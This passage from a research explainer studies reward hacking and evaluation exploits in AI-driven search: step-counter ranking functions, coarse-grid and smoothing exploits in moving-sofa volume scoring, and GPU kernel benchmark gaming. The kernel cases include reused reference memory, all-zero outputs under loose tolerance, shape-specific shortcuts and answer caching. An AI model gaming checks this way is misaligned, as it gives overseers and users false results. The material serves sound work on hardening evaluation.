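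Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that resolution is always possible in characteristic zero, which includes the real and complex numbers. In positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself a certain number of times gives 0, the familiar ranks sometimes rise after a blow-up. Resolution in positive characteristic was still an open problem for dimension four and above when Bérczi published *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* in February 2026. Bérczi wrote a simplified simulator of the blow-up process and described each stage by a list of numerical features. AlphaEvolve evolved functions that turned these features into a rank, and the harness counted how often the ranks broke the rules for a ranking function.

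In the first few runs, some of the evolved functions exploited signals in their input that changed with time. One such signal was the number of exceptional divisors created so far (the extra pieces that blow-ups add to the shape), which serves as a step counter. For example, a function could return a rank of 100 minus this number, which would fall from 100 to 70 over 30 steps, the simulation's limit in the main experiments. The rank would fall at every step whatever the singularity looked like. It would also fall during a process that never ended, so the decrease is no evidence that this process ends.

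Bérczi responded by giving the function only features calculated from the current state, with no access to the run's history or to random numbers. The revised harness also runs a determinism test, which calls the function twice with the same features and requires the same answer. This test would reject a function that counted its own calls internally, since it might return 93 and then 92 for the same input. But a function that reads a counter in its input gives the same answer both times and passes, so the counter has to be removed from the input.

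The 26 features in the final list may still partly reveal how many steps have passed. They include the total multiplicity of the exceptional pieces, which rises with each blow-up as long as the simulator keeps choosing the same coordinate. The total drops back when the coordinate changes, so it tracks the number of steps much less reliably than a full count would. It also measures something that mathematicians use in genuine ranking functions, which is a reason to keep it.

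Bérczi also had to repair the rule for falling ranks. At first the harness required a lower rank at every step, so it rejected any function that allowed a temporary pause. Bérczi relaxed the rule to require that the best rank so far improve at least once in every five steps, which still guarantees an end if the ranks cannot fall forever. One function met the new rule on all 71 test singularities, but its two components could take fractional values, which can fall forever, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Its perfect score therefore did not guarantee an end. Bérczi then obtained a five-component function whose discrete values cannot fall forever, and it also had no violations on the 71 cases.

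### From 71 cases to a general claim

The five-component function inspired a conjecture about a whole class of singularities, but Bérczi then found a counterexample. The step counter had gained its score through a false acceptance, whereas this function did meet the harness's requirements on each of the 71 cases. The mistake was to expect that it would also meet them on all other cases.

A conjecture about every singularity is false if it fails for just one, and 71 successful tests could easily miss rare failures. If a conjecture failed for 1% of all singularities of the relevant kind, a random sample of 71 would contain no failure 49% of the time, and a random sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time. Bérczi's cases were chosen for difficulty rather than at random, which makes success on them more impressive. However, AlphaEvolve had also selected the function for succeeding on exactly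 those cases, so the success is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Bérczi extended the benchmark to 100 adversarial cases, including the counterexamples. A new search produced another five-component function with no violations on any of them, and the experiments led to two new conjectures. These conjectures have passed a harder test than the first one did, but the evidence for them is still a lack of violations on test cases. The simulator also keeps only the exponents in a shape's equation and discards the coefficients, so a function that works for every case in the simulator might still fail for real singularities.

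The 67-problem study contains a clearer example of a general task scored on special cases. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one uncovered cell in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked for grids of every size, but scored it only on grids whose side lengths were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, including the contest's 2025 × 2025 grid (2025 is 45²). One such program performed inconsistently on other sizes.

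Testing more sizes would have exposed the weakness, but only a proof can cover every size. For one general construction in the study, the team used two other AI systems to write a proof and convert it into a form that a computer could check.

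## The three-dimensional moving sofa: gains that vanished on a finer grid

In 1966 Leo Moser asked for the largest flat shape that can move around a right-angled corner in a hallway one unit wide. In 1992 Joseph Gerver described a shape with an area of about 2.2195, and in 2024 Jineon Baek proved that no larger shape can get around the corner. In the three-dimensional version of this moving sofa problem, which is still open, a solid body has to pass through a corridor with a one-unit square cross-section that turns first sideways and then upwards. AlphaEvolve found a motion that lets through a body with a volume of at least 1.81. Two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.739 and 1.770.

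*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) raised the record to 1.8558 with ordinary numerical optimisers. No language model proposed candidates, although Claude helped with the writing and parts of the code. The optimisers still exploited the scoring function, and Tang measured how much by rescoring the same motions with more accurate methods.

The false scores did not look suspicious because they were far below the only proven limit. *An upper bound for the three-dimensional moving sofa problem* (Tang, 2026) showed with computer assistance that no body with a volume above 3.4083 can pass, so a false score of 1.89 looks like a modest new record. In AlphaEvolve's overlap problem, by contrast, scores above a proven limit had revealed the error.

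### How the certifier measures a body

The code published with *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* includes a certifier, a program that calculates a volume from a motion. The user supplies a path, which is a list of poses. Each pose consists of three coordinates for the body's position and three angles for its orientation. The certifier moves a block measuring 4 × 1 × 1 along the path and removes every part that would leave the corridor on the way. The body is whatever remains, so a better path leaves a larger body. The calculation has four stages:

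1. **Smooth the motion.** The certifier adds intermediate poses until neighbouring poses differ by at most 0.005 in position and 0.05° in each angle. Tang's paths grew to just over 7,000 poses.
2. **Break it into substeps.** Each step becomes a move along the first axis, a move along the second, a move along the third, and then a rotation.
3. **Track grid points.** The certifier fills the block with a regular grid of points and keeps those that stay inside the corridor during every substep.
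4. **Count cubes.** A small cube between grid points counts only if its eight corners survive along with all the neighbouring points one layer further out, 64 points in total.

With points 0.001 apart, the block contains four billion cubes. The best path kept 1,855,840,409 of them, which gives the record volume.

The third stage tests a finite number of positions, but its result for each point holds for the whole movement. Any line parallel to one of the corridor's axes meets the corridor in a single segment, so a point that is inside at both ends of a straight substep stays inside throughout. For a rotation, the certifier draws a box around the point's arc and tests the box's eight corners. Tang proved that such a box lies inside this corridor whenever its corners do.

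Coarse settings make the result smaller, much like the conservative scoring Tao recommends. On the same grid, AlphaEvolve's path scores 1.7701 if neighbouring poses may differ by up to 0.05 and 1°, and 1.8179 under the tighter limits. Paths are therefore comparable only under identical settings. The certifier also has a bug that causes false rejections. If a substep has no rotation, the certifier divides zero by zero and reports a volume of 0. Tang's hand-designed path had three such steps, so Tang added rotations of less than 0.05° to them.

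### A faster score for the search

Certifying one path takes about 27 minutes on a powerful graphics processor with points 0.002 apart, and 3.4 hours with points 0.001 apart, which is too slow for a search that tries thousands of paths. Tang's search score takes 0.4 seconds in its fastest form. It divides the block into cells and counts a cell if its centre is inside the corridor at every listed pose. It does not check the rest of the cell or the movement between poses, and the optimisers exploited both omissions.

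The size of the cells affects the score. Suppose part of the body is a slab with one face on a cell boundary. If the cells are 0.01 wide, their centres lie 0.005, 0.015 and so on from that face, and the score counts the centres that the slab covers.

| True thickness | Measured with cells 0.01 wide | Measured with cells 0.005 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0149 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 0.0151 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

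Thickening the slab by 0.0002 doubles its measured thickness on the coarse grid but doesn't change the measurement on the finer one. Such errors mostly cancel over an arbitrary surface, but an optimiser can adjust the path until many parts of the surface lie just beyond a row of centres, which makes the errors add up.

Tang started from a path designed by hand. The body has to twist by 90° along the way, and this path does all the twisting inside the second corner, where the corridor is open above and leaves more room. Tang then adjusted 84 numbers that describe corrections to the path, using CMA-ES, a standard method that tries random variations on a current best guess and moves the guess towards those that score well. After 38,336 evaluations, the winning path scored 0.0138 higher than the hand-designed one on a grid with cells 0.01 wide, but only 0.0033 higher with cells half as wide.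 The certifier later put the gain at 0.0031. About three quarters of the apparent improvement had come from the coarser grid, and re-scoring once on a finer grid was enough to reveal this.

In the next search, Tang re-scored the best 8 of every 32 candidates on the finer grid and used that ranking to choose which ones to build on. This took about a quarter as much computation as scoring every candidate finely. *BiFE* (2026), a system that evolves decision rules for optimisation software, similarly ranks all its programs with a quick-to-compute score and also runs the leading ones on real problems. In Tang's search, the gap between the winner's coarse and fine scores shrank from 0.0113 to 0.0069. Some exploitation remained, probably because a candidate still needed a high coarse score to reach the second check.

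### A smooth score that rose as the body shrank

For the final stage Tang switched to gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change in each pose would affect the score and then moves every pose in the direction that raises it. A count of cells gives no direction, because a tiny change in the path usually leaves the count the same. Tang therefore let each cell contribute a fraction,

contribution = 1 / (1 + e^(−βm)),

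where m is approximately the smallest distance between the cell's centre and a wall during the motion, and is negative if the centre ever leaves the corridor. The number β sets how sharply the contribution changes from 0 to 1 at the wall.

A cell whose centre always stays at least 0.002 inside the corridor belongs to the body, and moving it another 0.002 from the wall does not make the body any larger. But that move raises the cell's contribution from 0.65 to 0.77 when β = 300, compared with a rise from 0.998 to nearly 1 when β = 3,000. The score with β = 300 therefore rewards clearance from the walls, and an optimiser can raise it by giving some cells more room while pushing others out of the corridor.

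Tang compared the smooth score with the actual count of cells along an optimisation run. With β = 300, the Spearman rank correlation between them was −0.94 (+1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order), so the body shrank almost steadily as its score rose. About 43% of the body's cells each added well under a full cell to the score. When Tang raised β to 3,000 and also sharpened a second smoothing setting, which estimates the smallest distance over all poses, the share of partly counted cells fell to 6.6% and the correlation rose to between +0.93 and +0.97.

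Tang measured the correlation along the optimiser's own path, which matters because a correlation can weaken as a search proceeds. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable substitute reward as one that correlates with the true reward under a starting policy. In the paper's examples of reward hacking, the correlation is clear at first and breaks down during training. A score that looks reliable on ordinary candidates can therefore mislead a search that has moved away from them.

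A high correlation during the search is not enough either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in several environments where the proxy and true rewards were still clearly positively correlated after training. In Tang's case, the correlation compares the smooth score with a count of cells, so it cannot reveal errors in the count itself. Three such errors appeared once the optimiser was running.

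### Stale interpolation and stretched spacing

Gradient ascent adjusted 512 control poses, and the score calculation added intermediate poses between them. To keep the calculation fast, Tang used the starting path to work out how many intermediate poses each gap needed, then kept those numbers fixed as the control poses moved.

If two control poses are 0.09 apart and the smoothing rule allows steps of at most 0.05, one intermediate pose is enough. If the optimiser then moves the control poses to 0.12 apart, the rule requires two intermediate poses, but the stored structure still has only one. The score then checks the motion at too few places, so some cells survive even though they would have hit a wall between the checked poses.

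In an early run, the optimiser stretched the spacing by about 30%, and the score rose to 1.890. When Tang recalculated the intermediate poses from the same final path, the score was 1.841. The hand-designed starting path scored about 1.878 in Tang's other measurements, so the run had probably made the body smaller. To fix this, Tang recalculated the intermediate poses every 25 iterations or 45 minutes. In the final run, the stored and recalculated scores differed by 0.000025 on average.

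Lehman and colleagues describe a similar exploit, in which simulated soft robots also influenced how closely the checker examined them. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed them out again, and the energy from that push moved them along.

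Tang also wanted to discourage the stretching directly. Penalising the number of poses that the path would need after fresh smoothing gives gradient ascent no direction, because this is a whole number that small changes rarely affect. Dropping the rounding makes the penalty continuous, but it then understates the effect of stretching on a path that a search has already optimised, where many gaps are just below the limit. A gap at 97% of the limit needs no intermediate pose, but if it grows by a tenth it reaches 107% and needs one. For such a path, Tang found that a uniform stretch of 10% multiplied the true number of poses by 1.467, while the continuous penalty increased by a factor of only 1.042, below the 1.05 threshold for Tang's alarm.

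The penalty that worked approximates each jump in the count with a steep but smooth curve and adds a separate term for any gap that approaches the limit. Tang still judged the runs by the exact number of poses, which grew by 2.0% in the final run, compared with 30.5% in the run that had reached 1.890.

### Refining the grid as an audit

With both repairs in place, a trial run on cells 0.01 wide gained 0.0040. When Tang re-scored the result on cells 0.005 wide, only 0.0005 of the gain was left. The coarse score determined which paths the run visited, so choosing the best of them by fine score would not have been enough. Tang therefore moved the optimisation to cells 0.005 wide and reserved cells 0.0025 wide for checking the outcome.

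The final run started from the winner of the first CMA-ES search and took 118 steps in 14.8 hours. The table gives the scores of its first and last paths on three grids.

| | Cells 0.01 wide | Cells 0.005 wide (optimised) | Cells 0.0025 wide (audit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting path | 1.8926 | 1.8813 | 1.8824 |
| Final path | 1.8828 | 1.8898 | 1.8879 |
| Change | −0.0098 | +0.0085 | +0.0055 |

On the coarse grid, the final path scores worse than the path it started from. The first search selected the starting path for its score on that grid, which was too high by about 0.011, and the final run lost this false advantage. Anyone comparing the two paths only on the coarse grid would have rejected the final one, which was the best path the project found.

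About two thirds of the gain remained on the audit grid. The certifier, which is even stricter, measured a gain of 0.0045 with points 0.002 apart and 0.0040 with points 0.001 apart. By the strictest measure available, then, roughly half of the improvement on the optimised grid was real. A single refinement was enough to show that the path had improved, but it overstated the size of the gain.

Engineers met the same problem before language models wrote programs. *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (Pimanov and Oseledets, 2017) studies how to distribute conducting material so that heat escapes well. Lower scores are better, and the standard calculation always underestimates a design's true score. The error is large for checkerboard patterns, so optimisers produce them. On the grid used for the optimisation, a checkerboard design scored 4.57 (in units of 10⁻⁵) and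 beat an alternative at 4.63. On a grid eight times finer, the checkerboard scored 5.25 and the alternative 4.76. Pimanov and Oseledets had obtained the alternative by adding an estimate of the numerical error to the score, which penalised designs the calculation handled poorly. This corrects for the error during the search, whereas re-scoring on a finer grid only exposes it afterwards.

Re-scoring helps because a search tends to select candidates whose scores benefited from lucky errors, and a second measurement makes different errors. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design aircraft wings, calls this selection effect the optimizer's curse. A large search suffers more from it when the score is only weakly related to the true result. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) scored candidates after one round of training and measured their final results after twenty.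 In an image-recognition test where the scores and final results were almost uncorrelated, brute-force search had the highest average score of the five methods and the lowest average final result.

The more trusted measurement can be of a different kind, not just a finer version of the same calculation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, searched for variants of a fluorescent protein using a model trained on sequences close to the natural one. As the search moved away from those sequences, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9. Their own system uses predictions only to decide which candidates to evaluate fully, and builds on a candidate only after that evaluation. This stops a wrongly accepted candidate from becoming a parent, but slows the search.

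Tang recommends repeating the trusted measurement on a schedule that the optimiser cannot predict. A fixed interval was enough here because gradient ascent does not use the timing of the checks. Like any held-out test, the trusted measurement also has to be kept out of the optimisation. If Tang had selected paths by their scores on the audit grid, the audit would have needed an even finer grid.

### The certified volumes

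Tang ran every path through the unmodified certifier with the same limits on the smoothing.

| Path | Points 0.002 apart | Points 0.001 apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's path | 1.8179 | not run |
| Hand-designed path | 1.8279 | 1.8492 |
| First CMA-ES search | 1.8310 | 1.8518 |
| CMA-ES with fine re-scoring | 1.8340 | not run |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8355 | 1.8558 |

The fair comparison with AlphaEvolve is 1.8355 against 1.8179, a gain of 0.0176. Comparing 1.8558 with the published 1.81 would exaggerate the progress, because the finer grid alone adds about 0.02 to any of these paths. The hand-designed twist contributed 0.0100 of the gain, and numerical optimisation added the other 0.0076. An uncorrected exploit could easily have exceeded this gain, since the stale interpolation alone had inflated one score by 0.049.

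### Gaps in the certifier's proof

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes its figure of 1.81 as a rigorous lower bound, but Tang found that one stage of the certifier lacks a proof. The surviving sample points stay inside the corridor, but the published code only asserts that the cubes between them do too. The corridor's inner edge at each turn sticks out towards the moving body and could cut into a cube without touching any of the surrounding sample points. The cut could be about as deep as the distance between points. The strict limits on the motion may leave enough margin to rule this out, but nobody has shown that they do.

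The problem also requires the body to be in one piece, which the certifier does not test. Tang rebuilt all five bodies on two coarser grids and found a single connected piece each time, which makes a break at the finer settings unlikely. Tang also suggests repeating the final count in verified arithmetic.

Tang argues that these gaps affect every published volume equally, so the comparisons between paths remain valid. That is right for the certifier's scores, which all come from the same program. It holds for the true volumes only if the counting error is about the same for each path, and Tang's own measurements on the coarse grid show that a grid can overstate one path's volume and understate another's. The certifier's extra layer of points and much finer grid should keep any such difference small. A proof of the counting rule would remove the doubt for both AlphaEvolve's path and Tang's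 paths.

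## GPU kernels: speedups that the benchmark mismeasured

A GPU kernel is a program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip's many parallel processors. AI models spend most of their running time in kernels, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and use. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, supplies standard kernels for common operations. Engineers who need more speed write their own, often in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform.

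A kernel benchmark has to check that a new kernel gives the right output and runs faster. *KernelBench* (2025) sets 250 tasks, each a PyTorch program for which a language model must write a faster replacement. The harness runs both programs on random inputs of a fixed shape, compares their outputs, and calculates the speedup by dividing PyTorch's running time by the new kernel's. This speedup is meaningful only if the output check catches kernels that skip required work, since that is the easiest way to save time.

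### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch. Users who tried the kernels soon disputed this, and one measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report.

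By 24 February the company had issued a correction. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes it as saying that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a longer extract in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credits readers such as the X user main_horse with the discovery. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the harness, and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, Ha expected the corrected gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That would be a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

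The exploit relied on reused memory. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford group behind the benchmark, lists the same trick among the common ones. It can work like this:

1. The harness runs the PyTorch program, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness releases a block that holds the answer, but nothing erases its contents.
3. The new kernel requests space for its output and receives the same block.
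4. The kernel does nothing and returns the block, which still contains PyTorch's answer.

The kernel's output matches PyTorch's exactly, and its running time is close to zero. Adding test inputs would not help, because PyTorch would leave the correct answer in memory for each one. The harness has to prevent the kernel from reading that answer, for example by running the two programs in separate processes or by overwriting the memory before the kernel starts.

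### Speedups before and after the repair

In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues tested a new version of the system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that involve single operations or short chains of them. The average speedup was 3.13x. It fell to 1.49x after they removed the tasks they considered compromised, of which their lists contain 88.

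Many of the 88 tasks had nothing to do with memory. In one, the PyTorch program multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix by building the full diagonal matrix, including all its zeros, and performing a complete matrix multiplication. A kernel that simply multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry ran 51 times faster. Its output was correct and it did save time, but any competent programmer would have avoided the slow version.

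Another task applies softmax to a single number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so a list of one number always becomes 1, and the task's final output is the same for every input. One kernel hard-coded that output and ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. This kernel is also correct, and the fault is in the task. The Scaling Intelligence Lab later repaired tasks of this kind in KernelBench itself.

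Lange and colleagues also built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values and times it in more than one way. On its tasks, the system reached speedups of up to 2.5x for the forward pass, in which a model computes its output, and smaller ones for the backward pass used in training. Before running a kernel, the system used language models to check it for errors. They were right about 73% to 82% of the time on the examples used to tune them, which is accurate enough to save computing time but not to replace the tests.

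The original kernels are still available in Sakana's public archive of about 30,000, which *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If a review found that it gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

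### A tensor of zeros

A kernel can also compute a wrong output itself and still pass if the tolerance is too wide. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports this problem in KernelBench's softmax task, where the correct outputs are very small. The kernel must apply softmax to each of 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers. The outputs in a row add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, and the largest is about 0.000004.

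KernelBench accepts an output if every entry satisfies

|y − ŷ| ≤ τ + τ × |ŷ|,

where y is PyTorch's value, ŷ is the new kernel's value and τ is the tolerance. For ordinary 32-bit numbers τ is 0.0001, and for the less precise 16-bit format that Agarwal and colleagues used it is 0.01. If a kernel returns a tensor (an array of numbers) filled with zeros, then ŷ = 0 and the condition shrinks to |y| ≤ τ. The largest y is 0.000004, so every entry passes even at the stricter setting.

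The weakness resembles the tolerance that let AlphaEvolve pass off a triangle with clipped corners as a counterexample. Here the remedy is to measure the error relative to the size of the correct output:

relative error = ‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a tensor of zeros this is ‖y‖ / ‖y‖ = 1, or 100%, and Agarwal and colleagues allow only 2%. They also compare how much of the output the kernel filled in, and they test properties that any correct answer must have, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

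Two of their own kernels had exploited the tolerance. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The other filled in only 0.3% of the output. The table compares both with a correct kernel and a tensor of zeros. Its relative errors are calculated from the descriptions of the outputs.

| Output | KernelBench's check (τ = 0.01) | Relative error | Share filled in | Row sum |
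|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct softmax | pass | about 0 | 100% | 1 |
| All zeros | pass | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Softmax on blocks of 1,024 | pass | about 383 | 100% | 384 |
| Mostly unfilled | pass | about 1 | 0.3% | 0.0026 |

The relative error and the row sum expose all three wrong outputs. Agarwal and colleagues write that any one of their checks detects both kernels they found, but checking how much of the output was filled in does not seem to catch the kernel that worked in blocks, because that kernel wrote to the whole output.

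The mostly unfilled kernel had a reported speedup of 283, which was physically impossible and prompted the investigation. The other had a believable speedup of 1.741, and Agarwal and colleagues treated it as their best result for two days. A model wrote both kernels without a search that rewarded high scores, and the benchmark accepted them.

A tensor of zeros passes 4 of the 60 tasks they examined at the looser tolerance and 2 at the stricter one. The flaw is easy to recreate. When they wrote 12 new tasks for recommendation systems, one task in their first draft had outputs only slightly larger than the tolerance, so they had to rescale its starting values.

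### Shortcuts that fit the test inputs

The choice of test inputs causes other false acceptances. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, ReLU returns them unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes a kernel by GPT-5.5 that checks whether the input has the shape used in the test. If it does, the kernel returns the input unchanged, with a reported 374-fold speedup. For any other shape, it runs a correct version of ReLU.

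Testing more shapes would therefore miss the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shapes the same and ran each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negated inputs exposed the ReLU kernel and most of the other shortcuts of this type. Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still appeared faster than PyTorch, and manual inspection confirmed four more exploits.

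The tolerance is still too loose, even with the extra inputs. For softmax rows as long as those above, multiplying the inputs by 3 raises the largest correct output to only about 0.000008. Zhang and colleagues allow an error of 0.001, so a tensor of zeros would pass on all four sets of inputs.

Some kernels pass the correctness check but lack a property that users need. AI services often process several requests together in a batch, and a kernel is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the others in its batch. In *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), 94.9% of the generated kernels passed the correctness check, but only 67.6% of the final kernels that passed showed no violation of batch invariance. When the system also tested for batch invariance during the search, that share rose to 91.9% and the kernels kept about 92% of their speedup, so most of the speedup had not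 depended on violating batch invariance.

### False timing

A kernel with the right output can still have a false speedup. The main processor sends instructions to the GPU and continues without waiting for the results. If the harness stops timing before the GPU has finished, the kernel looks faster than it is. The same happens if the kernel does its work in one queue of GPU instructions while the harness times another.

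Very short tasks cause a different error, because the measured time includes starting the kernel. If starting it takes 0.010 ms and the calculation takes 0.003 ms, a kernel that calculates twice as fast cuts the total from 0.013 to 0.0115 ms, a measured speedup of only 1.13. Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that were too short to measure speedups properly, and enlarged their inputs until each took between 1 and 15 ms. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. However, larger inputs can push outputs further below a fixed tolerance, as happens with softmax, whose outputs shrink as its rows grow.

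Caching can produce the largest false speedups. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to write kernels for FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark of operations from large language models. In early runs, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times. The harness timed each kernel repeatedly on the same input tensors, so an agent had written a kernel that stored its first answer and returned it whenever the same tensor came back. The answers were correct, but the harness was mostly timing lookups of the stored answer.

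Luo and colleagues responded by forbidding such caches in every agent's instructions. A harness that supplies new inputs for each timed run would protect better, because it does not depend on agents following instructions. Still, their later results include a real gain. In the official evaluation of a 2026 kernel contest, their kernel for one operation ran 1.71 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of expert-written kernels.

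A huge speedup can be legitimate. The same team reports a kernel that runs 1,101 times faster than a PyTorch program at selecting the 2,048 most relevant items from a list. If the list has fewer than 2,048 items, the answer is the whole list. The PyTorch program scores every item anyway, while the new kernel skips the scoring for short lists and is still correct for every input. FlashInfer's expert-written kernel was already 52 times faster than the PyTorch program, so the new kernel is about 21 times faster than FlashInfer's.

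Physical limits provide a more reliable test than the size of the speedup. Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100 chip:

- The calculation needs 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, arithmetic operations. The chip can perform at most 990 trillion per second, so this takes at least 0.138 ms.
- The chip must read two matrices and write one, about 96 megabytes in total. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes at least 0.029 ms.

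A measured time below 0.138 ms must therefore be wrong. This test would expose a kernel that does nothing, but it cannot detect a modest false speedup. The softmax kernel's speedup of 1.741 raised no suspicion.

Timing errors can also hide real speedups. Agarwal and colleagues once withdrew a genuine result because their timing loop paused between runs, which let the chip slow down. Three speedups from the first timings also disappeared when the measurements were repeated properly.

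### The choice of baseline

A speedup also depends on the speed of the program it is compared with. Recent NVIDIA chips offer a mode called TF32, which multiplies 32-bit numbers much faster at slightly lower precision. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off, although one line of code turns it on. A kernel that only called NVIDIA's standard library with TF32 on could therefore appear much faster than PyTorch.

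Zhang and colleagues turned the mode on for PyTorch and added their extra inputs. They tested seven models, giving each five attempts per task with no feedback between attempts. The average speedup of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, where a value below 1 means slower than PyTorch.

The new baseline accounts for most of the fall, although Zhang and colleagues present it partly as evidence of reward hacking. The new baseline alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, the extra inputs alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. On chains of operations, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra inputs then cut it to 0.85. Exploits mattered more on single operations, where the extra inputs lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

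Despite the low average, GPT-5.5's kernels beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks even after both corrections. In a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5's speedup on chains of operations was 1.63x. Much of the gain came from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to go back to memory.

A benchmark can also make the comparison fair by forbidding the less precise mode. The company Turing does this for 32-bit tasks in its own benchmark, which it announced in *Introducing KernelQuest* (2026). In one task, 11 of 12 runs beat the target speedup of 1.63, but only the slowest of the 11 was valid. Seven of the others had used the less precise mode. Across all 1,200 runs, 170 reached their target speed but failed another check. A benchmark therefore needs to state the precision each task requires, because that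 determines whether a kernel that uses TF32 is an exploit.

Newer models with more attempts do better against PyTorch. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let an agent improve each kernel over up to 100 rounds, with checks for forbidden code and reused reference outputs. Its kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch's standard mode for 47 of the 50 complete models in KernelBench. This shows that substantial speedups remain with better checking, but it doesn't directly update Meta's figure, because the study used a different procedure and counted wins on those tasks instead of averaging speedups.

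### Real gains on a narrow range of inputs

Some kernels are correct and really faster in the benchmark, but lose their advantage elsewhere. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often this happens. Three language models wrote kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography on an Apple chip, as part of an evolutionary search that kept only the best kernel so far. Gallego then tested the final kernel once on a configuration the search had never run, such as a different size or type of data.

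In 53 cases, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the configurations used in the search. In 16 of these (30%), the speedup did not carry over to a new configuration. Two of the 16 gave wrong results, ten ran slower than the starting kernel, and four ran at about the same speed. Some of these differences could be noise, because they are small and Gallego tested each kernel only once on the new configuration. The table shows five cases.

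| Task and model | Speedup in the search | New configuration | Speedup there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 | degree 3 instead of 2 | 0.90 |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform (GPT-5.5) | 2.95 | a 256 × 256 × 256 cube | 0.23 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method (Opus 4.7) | 10.6 | dimension 24 instead of 8, 16 or 32 | wrong output |
| Sorting numbers into buckets (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87 | unevenly distributed numbers | 1.02 |
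| Wave simulation (Opus 4.7) | 1.26 | a 128 × 128 × 128 grid | 1.00 |

In the sumcheck case, the model added a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a slow general path for everything else. Gallego classed nine of the 16 failures as this kind of selective tuning, although the instructions had asked for kernels that handled any configuration. Another three relied on features of the test data, such as evenly spread numbers. The wave simulation is one of two harmless cases. Its starting kernel already used nearly all the available memory bandwidth on the new grid, so no kernel could have shown a gain there.

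The 30% figure includes harmless cases and misses others that should count. For three tasks, the instructions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and models wrote special code paths for it. Those kernels passed the final test. When Gallego removed the information and reran the searches, all four special paths disappeared. A held-out test is therefore useful only if the model cannot guess its contents, and standard sizes in cryptography are easy to guess.

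Zhang and colleagues regard specialising a kernel for one shape as legitimate optimisation, and an engineer who always runs a model with the same shape doesn't need speed on other shapes. In *JustGoal* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 tuned kernels for one shape at a time and averaged 1.18 times the speed of expert-written reference kernels, while the older Opus 4.8 averaged 0.51 times. Fable 5.1's speedup is a real gain for users who need those shapes. Tuning for some shapes can also speed up others. *ForgeStencil* (2026) reports an average speedup of 4.11 on the cube-shaped grids it tuned for and 4.04 on long or thin grids it had not targeted.

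### Kernels inside a complete model

Even a kernel that works for every input may contribute little to the program that uses it. If an operation takes a share s of the total running time and a new kernel makes it σ times faster, the saving is

s × (1 − 1/σ).

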